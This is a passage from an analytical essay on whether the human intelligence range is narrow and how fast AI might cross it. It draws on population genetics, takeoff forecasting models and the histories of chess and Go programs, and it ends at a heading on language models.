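Rarer variants do tend to have larger effects, as predicted. Van den Berg and colleagues put the effects of variants in the known rare-variant genes at about 0.25 to 1 SD, and those of common variants typically below 0.1 SD. But the simple equation can't explain the common ones. For a harmful version to have a frequency of 20 per cent, hs would have to be about 0.00000006, or one lost child in 17 million, which is so weak that chance would outweigh selection.

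Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues offer a different model in *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (2017). In their model, selection favours an intermediate value of each trait, and a variant that affects one trait often affects many others. A variant that raised test scores could then stay uncommon because it caused problems elsewhere in the body.

Grace's conclusion still holds under this model, since the spread would still depend on mutation and selection rather than on how hard the brain was to design. But how far the same design could surpass the ablest person depends heavily on which model is used.

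### How far the same design could go

The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argued that human intelligence could be far greater. He estimated that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, that the rarer version of each is usually the harmful one, and that their effects mostly add up.

In Hsu's simplest example, the harmful variant has a frequency of 10 per cent at each of 10,000 positions. An average person then has 1,000 harmful variants, someone 3 SD below average has about 1,100, and someone 3 SD above has about 900. Hsu suggested that the mathematician John von Neumann might have been 6 SD above average, which in this example would still leave him with about 800. The chance of a baby having none is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴⁵⁸.

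Hsu concluded that a person with essentially all the favourable versions would be about 100 SD above average. He took the square root of 10,000, leaving out the frequency of the variants for simplicity. In his own example, about 33 variants make a difference of one SD, so removing all 1,000 would add only about 30 SD. That would still be five times von Neumann's supposed lead over the average person.

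The estimate of 10,000 variants is also uncertain. Hsu compared pairs of people and looked for about 40 extra genetic differences per SD of difference in ability. Each pair differed at 261,000 positions, give or take 1,500, and the noise left after averaging was somewhat larger than the signal. He thought the true number was unlikely to be much above 10,000. But even 1,000 variants with the same frequency would leave room for about 10 SD, more than anyone has had.

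Breeders have achieved changes on this scale in other species. After more than 100 generations of selection, strains of maize bred for high and low oil content differ by some 32 times the original standard deviation, though the high-oil strain's rise above the original maize is smaller. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month and farm chickens almost one a day, which probably no wild chicken ever did. Neither case shows that intelligence would respond to selection as well, since raising oil content or egg production doesn't require improving reasoning. The chickens also suggest a limit, because a hen that already lays almost daily has little room to improve.

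The calculation works only if the genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range of living people. Hsu described biology as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets". He meant that people share the same complicated mechanisms and differ mainly in how much each one contributes, much as Tooby and Cosmides argued. Because harmful gene variants are uncommon, the same person rarely carries two particular variants that interact, so the differences between people look additive.

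That's a good reason to add up effects when comparing people with 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, but a weaker one for someone with none. Removing the first hundred might help a lot and the last hundred hardly at all, if by then something else limits the brain. Under the model of Simons and Bullaughey, some "favourable" versions might also damage health when combined.

Even if Hsu is right, his argument doesn't affect Grace's example of rocket cars. The person he imagines is the best instance of the existing design, and a machine with a different design has no human variants to correct. But his argument does matter for a machine that has the human design and its faults. Its builders could correct one fault after another and would have no reason to stop at 900 rather than at 700 or 100, so they would continue past the high end of the human range.

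### Quantities a builder can turn up

AI Impacts accepted that some explanations of variation in human intelligence would support stronger conclusions. If new improvements to the brain's architecture were rapidly making people more intelligent, such improvements would be fairly easy to find. If spending more energy on thinking made people substantially smarter, larger machines would probably be much more capable than smaller ones.

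*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* takes up this second possibility. Scott Alexander compared intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He also objected, correctly, that mutation load doesn't explain why the average person is so far above a mouse. Harmful mutations can explain why people fall short of the human design, but not how good the design is. Alexander combined the two ideas by suggesting that if evolution quickly scaled up the human brain until its best instances were far beyond other animals, people could fall a long way short of "Einstein" and still be well above chimpanzees.

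The weak correlation between brain volume and test scores doesn't rule out size as such a quantity, because human brains don't vary enough in size to show what a large change would do. If Nave and colleagues' rate of 0.14 SD per 100 cm³ held for much smaller brains, a chimpanzee, whose brain is about 800 cm³ smaller than their average participant's, would have an IQ of about 83. Either size matters much more over large differences than over small ones, or most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans comes from something other than size.

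A machine's builders can make much larger changes by buying more chips. Whether that is a small step depends on how much each addition costs and how much ability it brings.

The explanations predict different things about the human range and the room above it:

| Why people differ | Range among people | Room above the ablest people |
|---|---|---|
| A few mutations that each do serious damage | Most people near the top, with a long tail below | Little without a new design |
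| Thousands of slightly harmful variants | Roughly a bell curve, with everyone far below the best version | Possibly tens of SD with the same design |
| Variants that help one trait and harm another | Roughly a bell curve around a compromise | Limited in people, but perhaps not in machines that avoid the same costs |
| Adjustable quantities such as size or connectivity | As wide as the variation in those quantities allows | As far as further increases keep helping |

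More than one row can be true. The extra people with IQs below 50 fit the first row, and the many genetic variants with small effects fit the second and third. The bell curve of IQ scores doesn't help us choose between the rows, since test developers usually scale the scores to produce it. The second and third rows differ most on what a person with the favourable version at every position would be like, and nobody close to that has ever lived.

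## From a narrow range to a fast crossing

Similar brains are only the first premise of the argument for a fast crossing. Written out in full, it goes as follows:

1. The least and the most able people have minds of very similar design.
2. The development effort needed to turn one machine into a better one is proportional to the design distance between them.
3. AI passes through the human levels of ability in order, starting at the low end.
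4. Developers apply effort at a steady or rising rate.
5. Therefore AI crosses the human range in a short time.

The evidence on brains supports the first premise, at least for their broad layout. The second premise is much weaker. Grace's rocket cars show how it can fail when a machine isn't built like a brain, but it can also fail for two nearly identical machines. Suppose two AI models differ only in the setting that controls how strongly they adjust to each training example. A developer who knows the better value can type it in within seconds, while one who doesn't may have to train a thousand models to find it, even though the design distance is the same.

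Each improvement may also take more work than the last. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this possibility an "intelligence fizzle", though he argues for the opposite. In a fizzle, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains only log(w). Ten times the work brings one step of improvement, a hundred times brings two and a thousand times brings three. The design changes could all be equally small, yet each would take about ten times as much work as the one before.

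The third premise is reasonable for a single task, but not for intelligence in general, because a machine with uneven abilities crosses the human range at a different time in each task.

Recent history supports the fourth premise. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. They expect it can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before developers run into shortages of electricity and other limits, probably within a decade.

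### Short compared with what

A crossing can be short relative to the time AI took to reach the low end of the human range, which is Bostrom's claim, or short in absolute terms, like Yudkowsky's month. The first two premises give only a ratio between two amounts of effort. To convert that ratio into months, we also need to know how long AI took to reach the low end and how fast effort is growing.

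Suppose AI takes 70 years to reach the low end of the human range. The crossing would then take:

| Effort to cross the range, compared with all effort before it | If effort is steady | If effort doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 years | 7 weeks |
| 100% | 70 years | 2 years |
| 1,000% | 700 years | 7 years |

The percentages are invented, but the last column shows that the width of the range may have little effect on the time needed to cross it. When effort doubles every two years, half of all the work ever done falls in the latest two years. A range that requires as much work as the whole history of AI before it would therefore take only two years to cross. That is short compared with 70 years, so a relatively short crossing wouldn't show that the range took little development effort to cross.

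A narrow range can also take a long time to cross. If funding fell to a tenth of its steady level just as AI reached the low end, crossing the 5 per cent range would take 35 years.

### The argument from evolutionary time

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also argues for speed in a way that doesn't depend on how similar people are. Yudkowsky puts roughly 3.2 million years between Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, and Homo erectus, and roughly 1.8 million between Homo erectus and modern humans. If brains became much harder to improve as they got better, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one, and other species should have had time to catch up with the leader. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has poisons so good that it has displaced the rest.

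Yudkowsky then argues that engineers should find each step easier than evolution did, because natural selection is slow and has no foresight. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population. In a population of 500,000, successful spread takes about

2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations

He imagined engineers needing eighty years to build an AI at the level of Homo erectus, and asked whether it would be astonishing if they needed another ninety to reach the level of modern humans. Yudkowsky answered that it would.

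A rough calculation shows why. Animals have had brains for about 500 million years. If engineering effort were proportional to evolutionary time, and eighty years of work had covered all but the last 1.8 million years, the rest would take about three and a half months. It would take ninety years only if that last stretch were some 300 times as hard, per million years, as everything before it.

Yudkowsky accepted that engineers' effort might not be proportional to evolution's. They might find everything up to Homo erectus far easier than evolution did, and the last step only slightly easier. But he saw no evidence for this irregularity. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, so he compared human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and thought that anyone who could bake the cake should manage the icing.

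He also said that if the ninety years really happened, he would conclude that engineers had matched Homo erectus's performance without building anything like Homo erectus, using methods that didn't extend to what modern humans can do. His example was chess programs, which beat people by methods quite unlike human thought. This exception is large because it covers any AI that developers build without copying a brain. For such machines, the evolutionary record provides little evidence about which steps are hard.

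The argument is also limited to differences between species, because it relies on the fossil record. It gives some reason to expect AI to pass quickly from chimpanzee level to roughly human level, but not from the low end of the human range to the high end. "Einstein" and the "village idiot" belong to the same species and share the same evolutionary history, so no evolutionary time separates them, and the argument taken literally would imply that AI crosses the human range instantly.

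Another possible flaw is that we could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence did evolve, however unlikely that was. Yudkowsky explains the effect with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. Hardly anyone succeeds. Among those who do, a lock that usually takes a hundred hours will take about as long as one that usually takes ten. The time evolution took to complete a very hard step can therefore be a poor guide to how hard it was. But such steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, and a few million years is probably too short an interval to contain one, so the objection is more serious for the early stages of evolution than for the last one.

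### Feedback and the human level

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been debating these forecasts since late 2008. The 2013 paper sketches a rival view that Yudkowsky attributes to Robin Hanson, an economist, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has still grown at a roughly steady exponential rate. A single AI would contribute very little beside billions of people. AI progress would therefore depend mostly on the whole economy, and growth would speed up gradually as machines took over more of the work. (Gradual doesn't mean slow here. Hanson predicted that the economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.)

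This reply implies that an AI could climb from the low end of the human range to the high end without much effect on the pace of research, just as one extra Einstein would not transform the world economy. It does not address how wide the range is.

The reply is less convincing if developers can copy the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that cheaper running costs and more hardware could increase the number of AIs at a given level of ability about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would become more than 15 million in three years. Yudkowsky answered that past economic growth relied on human brains that nobody could upgrade, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to make itself faster, larger or better designed.

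In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh doubted that human intelligence is a tipping point, partly because of the history of science. He pointed out that Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin showed how little separates us from apes, so we should be wary of giving ourselves a special place again. Defenders of a tipping point reply that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh thought this reply assumes what it is meant to prove, because we don't yet know whether we are intelligent enough to design a machine that can start runaway growth.

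His objection counts against a forecast that AI will suddenly speed up when it reaches human level, but not against Yudkowsky's original picture, in which AI crosses the human range quickly because the range is short. If nothing special happens at human level, AI won't slow down there either.

Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. Better speech recognition had not improved the learning algorithms behind it. That was a fair description in 2016, but AI now does part of AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in AI research and development by January 2026.

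Even an AI that improves itself may run out of improvements. In one of Walsh's examples, each gain is half as large as the last. If a machine's ability starts at 1 and its first gain is 0.5, its ability approaches

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

In this case, the width of the human range determines whether the machine ever passes everyone. A machine that starts at the low end does so in two steps if the most able people are 1.5 times as able as the least able on the same scale, but never does if they are ten times as able. A machine whose gains keep growing would cross either range, and would need only a few more steps to cross the wider one.

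MacAskill and Moorhouse say that this second kind of growth requires each doubling of research effort on software to at least double the software's performance or efficiency, and to continue doing so. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI-driven research would make AI progress accelerate.

### The range in doublings of computing power

Chess offers a simple way to measure a human range in computing effort rather than ability. Faster hardware lets a chess program look further ahead, which raises its Elo rating. Most of the human range spans about 2,000 points, from a player rated 850 to Magnus Carlsen at about 2850.

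The number of points that a program gains from each doubling of computing power depends on the program and on how fast it already runs. The table assumes values of 50 and 100 points to show how the calculation works:

| | 50 points per doubling | 100 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed for 2,000 points | 40 | 20 |
| Increase in computing power | 1.1 trillion-fold | 1 million-fold |
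| Years, if it doubles every two years | 80 | 40 |
| Years, if it grows 4.5-fold a year | 18 | 9 |
| Years, if algorithms also improve 3-fold a year | 11 | 5 |

The two-year doubling is Walsh's figure for the number of transistors on a chip since 1975. The 4.5-fold growth is in the computing power used to train leading AI models. It comes largely from buying more chips, and nobody has increased spending on chess that quickly. The 3-fold figure is MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of how quickly better training algorithms reduce the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance.

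So a program could cross the range in five years even if doing so took a million times the computing power. The range looks enormous measured in computing power but fairly narrow in calendar time. On these assumptions, crossing the same 2,000 points could take anywhere from 5 to 80 years, even though chess players differ by just as much in each case.

An algorithm that searches more efficiently might add 500 points at once, which would remove the need for ten of the 40 doublings, or twenty years at the rate transistor counts double. An algorithm that makes better use of extra time might instead raise the gain per doubling from 50 to 100 points, which would halve the remaining time.

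Yudkowsky uses chess programs to show how much algorithms matter. By his figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined two billion moves per second (the usual figure is 200 million positions). The later program Deep Rybka 3.0 was far stronger than Kasparov on hardware that performed 2.8 billion basic operations per second. Examining a position takes many operations, so Deep Rybka reached its strength while examining far fewer positions per second than Deep Blue. Someone who measured the range only in hardware would have overestimated how much more hardware chess programs needed.

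### The human range inside forecasting models

Some recent forecasts of AI progress use numerical estimates of how much human researchers differ. The most detailed is *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It divides AI research into coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

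In the model, the median researcher at a leading AI company has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SD higher, has a taste of 3.7, meaning they get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Taste is log-normal, so every SD multiplies it by about 1.5. One piece of evidence for this pattern is a survey with just 12 responses, in which the multiplier per SD was about as large near the top as over the whole upper half. The project's forecasters say that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

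As an AI improves, it replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, so its progress through the lower half of the range matters little. By a rough calculation from the model's distribution, an AI that climbs from the bottom to the median raises the company's average taste by only about 12 per cent, and climbing from the median to the top then triples it.

The model also uses the human range as a unit for measuring AI above the human level. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above the median. The model measures these gaps in SD for taste, so this AI is three times as far above the median as the best human, and its taste is 3.7³, or about 51. If the gaps were differences in taste itself, its taste would be only 9.1. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's simpler model, said he had no idea whether an AI about 9 SD above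 the median would really find research ideas 50 times as good.

To forecast how fast AI will advance, the project looked at how quickly AI had crossed the human range on various past measures. The model's crossing speeds are therefore based on history rather than inferred from the similarity of human brains.

The most important question for the speed of takeoff is whether better taste alone can make progress accelerate. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles, and let β be the number of times the research needed for the next doubling of efficiency doubles. Better taste wins if m is greater than β. The time for each doubling of research speed, divided by the time for the previous one, is

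b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the median case, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. But in the 38 per cent of the model's simulations where b is below 1, progress accelerates from taste alone until it nears physical limits. Growing computing power and better coding also help, so AI can advance quickly even without this acceleration.

The ratio of 3.7 between top and median researchers affects m directly. If AI climbs the same number of SD for each doubling of software efficiency, a wider human range means that every SD adds more taste. Changing only this ratio in the median case gives approximately:

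| Top researcher's taste divided by the median researcher's | Time for each doubling divided by the previous one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 |

A wider range therefore makes takeoff faster, the reverse of what people usually infer in the debate about "Einstein" and the "village idiot". Progress from research taste alone accelerates if the best researchers are ten times as good as the median, but soon becomes very slow if they are only twice as good. This result assumes that AI improves by the same number of standard deviations in both cases. However, AI might take longer to master a skill on which people differ tenfold.

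With the parameter settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year in 26 per cent of simulations, and within three years in 43 per cent. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware production and the wider economy.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden instead treat better researchers as a larger number of ordinary ones. For example, making researchers one SD more productive might be equivalent to tripling their number, which might make progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further SD has the same effect, a tenfold speed-up takes a little under 6 SD. Davidson and Houlden expect a significant extra acceleration around the time AI surpasses the best humans in science and engineering.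 Like the AI Futures Project, they have to extend a pattern found among people to machines unlike any person.

METR's model leaves out research taste. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and its median forecast is that AI will automate 99 per cent of AI research and development in 2032. It uses differences between tasks rather than between researchers. To go from automating half of the tasks to 73 per cent, AI needs between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware with software efficiency. The model assumes that hardware grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency initially 5-fold, or 13-fold together. At that pace, the step would take between 7 and 20 months.

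This factor and the speed at which further software improvements become harder to find delay the forecast date the most. Kwa found that the date moves past 2036 only if both are high. He built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, and he doubted that anyone could test it on earlier data because AI had automated so little of AI research before 2025.

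## Games as evidence on both sides

There is almost no historical data to test METR's model against, but there is plenty for games. Programs have played against people since the 1950s, so we can estimate when machines entered the human range and when they left it. Katja Grace interpreted this record as decades of slow progress through human levels, while Yudkowsky interpreted the last few months of the Go record as a leap over those levels.

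### Decades in the human range

Around 2015, AI Impacts listed five tasks on which machines had come within the human range. Chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional. In checkers, a 1952 program could challenge a respectable amateur, and another, Chinook, reached world class in 1994.

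AI Impacts had less evidence for the other two tasks, the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and handling objects. At *Jeopardy!*, machines took two or three years to get from the level of the lower-ranked champions to the top, where IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts guessed that the distance from beginner to champion is at least four times as long, so machines would take a decade or more to cover it. For robots that handle objects, it had only an impression that they were as slow and clumsy as the least able people at some tasks. It also cited the roboticist Aaron Dollar, who estimated that twenty years of work had brought robotic grasping less than one per cent of the way to human level. His estimate fits the narrow view better than the wide one, because it implies that machines take a long time to reach the human range.

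Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) adds poker and backgammon, where AI took about two decades to cross the human range. She argued that a general AI made up of many such skills, each crossing that range at a different time, probably wouldn't improve much more abruptly than the individual skills.

Parts of the list are dated. The chess graph came from an article apparently written before 1993, so the last part of the graph was a forecast, which proved roughly correct. When the list was written, no Go program had beaten a professional in an even game. AI Impacts had hardly investigated robots, and its view that nobody expected them to reach normal human ability soon is now more than a decade old.

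AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the crossing from around 1957, when Alex Bernstein developed a program with a beginner's rating of about 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the top human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. The rating of 800 comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find.

The history of draughts is also unreliable evidence. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), a program by Arthur Samuel beat Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion, but he didn't win that title until 1966. Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley, but became champion in 1994 when he withdrew because of cancer after six draws. In 2007, researchers worked out how either side can guarantee a draw, so there is little room to play better than the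 best players already do.

### Go in six months

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* repeats a passage Scott Alexander wrote before he saw Grace's evidence. In 1997, the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who let it start with 11 stones on the board as a handicap. As of September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. The essay describes this as going from no professional wins to overwhelming dominance in six months.

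Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, wrote that the time when AIs were about as good as the best human players "was a week in late January." He expected a lopsided result whoever won, because DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance, and if human skill levels are close together, a program is unlikely to be within the human range on any particular date.

AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game made him less confident. He added that machines might stay partly superhuman, but with flaws that people can exploit, for longer than he had thought. He called this the "Kasparov Window".

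The six months look less dramatic once we convert Go ranks into handicap stones. Ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats each amateur grade as one stone and each professional grade as a third of a stone. On this scale, a beginner is 38 stones below a top professional, and the weakest professional is 2⅔ stones below the strongest. A program therefore crosses about 7 per cent of the range between its first win against a professional and beating the champion.

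The child in the 1997 story was no ordinary child either. He or she was probably one of three Taiwanese trainees for the professional ranks, whom computer-go.info rates as 6-dan amateurs. Each gave the program Handtalk 11 stones, and two of them lost. These results put Handtalk at about 6 kyu, so it had already covered 24 of the 38 stones. Programs needed about twenty more years for the other 14. (The conversion assumes that a stone means the same at every level, which is a simplification.)

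AlphaGo was also less of a break with the trend than many people thought. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage posted the day before the match with Lee, mentions a 2011 extrapolation by Hiroshi Yamashita that put superhuman Go four years away, only about a year too early. Rémi Coulom, who designed the rival program Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade.

Brundage did find some support for a narrow range. With the same algorithms, more hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional. He suggested that humans may occupy a fairly small band of possible skill. But the increase in hardware was large, from one graphics processor to 280. His better example was Atari video games, where AI was close to human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, its average score across games was about six times the human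 level.

### Three ways to count

The chess record gives three very different results, depending on what we count.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to the top of the human range, according to AI Impacts' recount. That is the number of calendar years in which people had programs that could beat beginners but not the best players.

**Years inside the range against years below it.** This is the count that the original claim concerns, because Yudkowsky's diagram and Bostrom's prediction both compare the human range with the climb up to it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, made the same comparison for two other games:

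| Game | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner level to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | About 4 years | About 38 years |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years |

StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time. Its entry stops at a high professional level because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten a strong professional but had not clearly surpassed all human players. The estimate of 0 years is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

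All four games are evidence against the diagram. Even if we count from 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to program a computer to play chess, computer chess was below the human range for only seven years, a seventh of the time it spent inside that range.

But chess may have very little room below the human range. As Alexander pointed out, mice can't play chess, and some people play it about as badly as anyone can. If a beginner is close to the lowest possible skill level, almost any program that follows the rules will start at human level. Reaching human level at chess therefore doesn't show that a mind at the low end of the human range is easy to build.

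*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In chess, it began with random moves and overtook Stockfish after four hours. Stockfish was far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero crossed the whole human range in less than four hours. In Go, it took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

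Critics reply that the first weak chess programs had appeared some sixty years earlier, and that AlphaZero's training was the last step in a long development. The four hours don't include the time spent inventing its methods and manufacturing its chips. The training time also depends on how many chips DeepMind used. Silver and colleagues generated the practice games on 5,000 specialised processors, and one of those processors would have needed more than two years to generate as many games as all 5,000 did in four hours.

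The third count therefore can't measure development effort, but it may matter for forecasts. If a company trains a new kind of system in a single run, the system could go from below human level to above it before anyone outside the company has used it. The public might have had weaker systems for decades, as it had with chess, without seeing the new one at an intermediate stage.

### Alexander's attempt to reconcile the two pictures

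Alexander had found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing, and he found Grace's evidence convincing too. His essay considers four ways both could be right. The first is Grace's own explanation, which is based on harmful mutations, but he thought it didn't account for the gap between a mouse and an average person.

The second is that people play chess with brains built for something else. The brain solves hard equations whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander imagined a child whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of the game's blocks, and it does only a few operations a second. Weak chess players may be imitating a chess computer just as inefficiently, while strong ones use much more of their brain's power. Some masters report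 that they simply see patterns, the way other people see a face.

This would explain why machines matched the weakest players so early and the best ones so late. Alexander offered driving as a counterexample, because it relies on what brains evolved to do, which is to recognise objects and move among them. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the levels of the worst and best human drivers. Driverless taxis have since carried passengers in several American cities, so the cars did not stay stuck, but they spent years at middling levels.

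The third explanation is that a machine can be far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or with animals in the road. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could still exploit the weaknesses of chess programs, and teams of humans and computers could beat either alone. A program's overall result might therefore stay within the human range for years even if none of its individual abilities were in that range.

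Alexander accepted that this happens but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. One good answer, from a commenter on the essay, is that people hold contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance, so nobody organises one in compiling spreadsheets. Some games became famous tests of AI because machines stayed in the human range at them for decades, which makes these games a biased sample of tasks.

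The fourth explanation is that the human range is immense. On the invented "Zoological IQ" scale, for example, chimpanzees score 20 and "Einstein" scores 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee level, steady progress would take another 45 years to reach "Einstein". Alexander thought this explanation fitted all the data but found it shocking. It would also make intelligence as easy to scale up as the hydrogen bomb in his example, whereas improving chess programs had taken a lot of work.

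These explanations imply different results for tasks that people evolved to do, such as seeing and walking. If machines were slow to cross the human range in chess because human brains are badly suited to it, they should cross the range faster in these tasks. If they were slow because the whole human range is very wide, they should be slow in these tasks too.

### What else affects the dates

AI Impacts measured how long chess programs took to cross the human range starting from a rating of 800, but an average player is rated about 1500. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish rating list that begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631, and puts the first program above human level in 2005. Starting from roughly the average player therefore shortens the crossing from 49 years to a little over 20.

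Most of the range of human skill in Go is the gap between people who have studied the game and people who haven't. One guess is that an average person could reach a few amateur dan with extensive training, and that equally trained people would span only about ten stones. The low end would then be about 2 kyu. Handtalk was still below that in 1997, so machines would have crossed this narrower range in less than twenty years. Recent crossings look faster partly because they, too, are measured over a narrower range. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts them at one to two years, but it counts from "well below expert", which can be far above the low end of the human range.

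Progress in game programs may partly reflect how many people worked on them. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time. A few amateurs did the work on computer Go until about 1990, when more programmers began to work on it full time. Facebook had one or two people on its Go program in 2015, and DeepMind had 15 to 20 on AlphaGo. Much of the delay in Go could reflect a lack of effort, and much of the final jump could reflect a large company's decision to try. This makes the record weaker evidence for either a narrow or a wide range of human intelligence.

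*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that chess programs used 38 per cent more computing power each year, on average, between 1957 and 2019. At that rate, a program at the end of the 49-year crossing used about seven million times as much as one at the beginning. Slower growth would have delayed the crossing.

Thompson and colleagues also found that computing power accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the programs' ratings. This probably overstates the effect of hardware, because algorithms improved over the same years and a correlation can't easily separate the two. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran old and new versions of Stockfish against each other with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the past decade's progress to hardware and the rest to better algorithms. Thompson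 and colleagues also mention a study that found a modern program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer, so by then programmers had the hardware they needed but not the right program.

In Go, the hardware changed too abruptly for a smooth comparison. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores. Less than a year later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion. Go programs also couldn't make much use of faster processors between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method let them.

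Grace suggested that general AI could cross the human range faster if it gained more from extra computing than chess programs do. Her rough calculation assumes that the standard deviation (SD) of brain size is about 10 per cent of the average, and that brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about a third. Doubling a brain's size would then add 7 SD in size and about 2 SD in intelligence, a gain of perhaps 300 chess rating points, compared with 30 to 60 for a program when its hardware is doubled. She called the correlations problematic, and the calculation extends them far beyond the usual sizes of human brains.

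The sample contains too many board games. AI Impacts said that most of its examples, including the ones it knew best, were board games, and that AI might cross the human range faster in other areas. Grace counted arithmetic, some narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games among the exceptions, where the crossing took years instead of decades. StarCraft widens the sample a little, but people didn't evolve to play it or board games.

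Image recognition is closer than games are to something humans evolved to do. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took three years to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories. Researchers had been working on computer vision since the 1960s, so this case fits Yudkowsky's picture well if we count all that work as time below human level. But the three years cover only the gap between a person who hasn't practised the categories and one who has, not the range from the least able people to the most able.

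### What a fair test would need

A fair test of the original claim would use tasks on which performance can fall far below the human range. Finding the way home and picking up an unfamiliar object are suitable because chimpanzees and small children can attempt them, and a machine can fail at them by a little or a lot. Researchers would have to choose the tasks before they knew how machines perform, to avoid picking only those on which machines and humans perform about equally well.

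They would also need scores from a broad sample of people with equal practice, rather than only one figure for beginners and one for champions. The low and high ends could then be set at fixed ranks, such as Wechsler's 2nd and 999th out of every 1,000 people.

Measuring the machines' progress would mean recording researchers' hours and computing power from the first serious attempt, then comparing the amounts used below the human range and inside it. Nobody kept such records for the amateurs who wrote the early Go programs. Even with good records, it would be hard to decide how much general work to include. Faster chips and better learning algorithms helped with many tasks at once, and counting all the work behind them as part of the progress from nothing to the low end of the human range would make almost any human range look narrow.

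## Language models as a test of the claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a fairer test than board games. They can be given most kinds of written work, and the early ones did most of it worse than almost any adult would. Their progress since then has led Yudkowsky to admit that part of his original view was wrong.

### The 2025 concession

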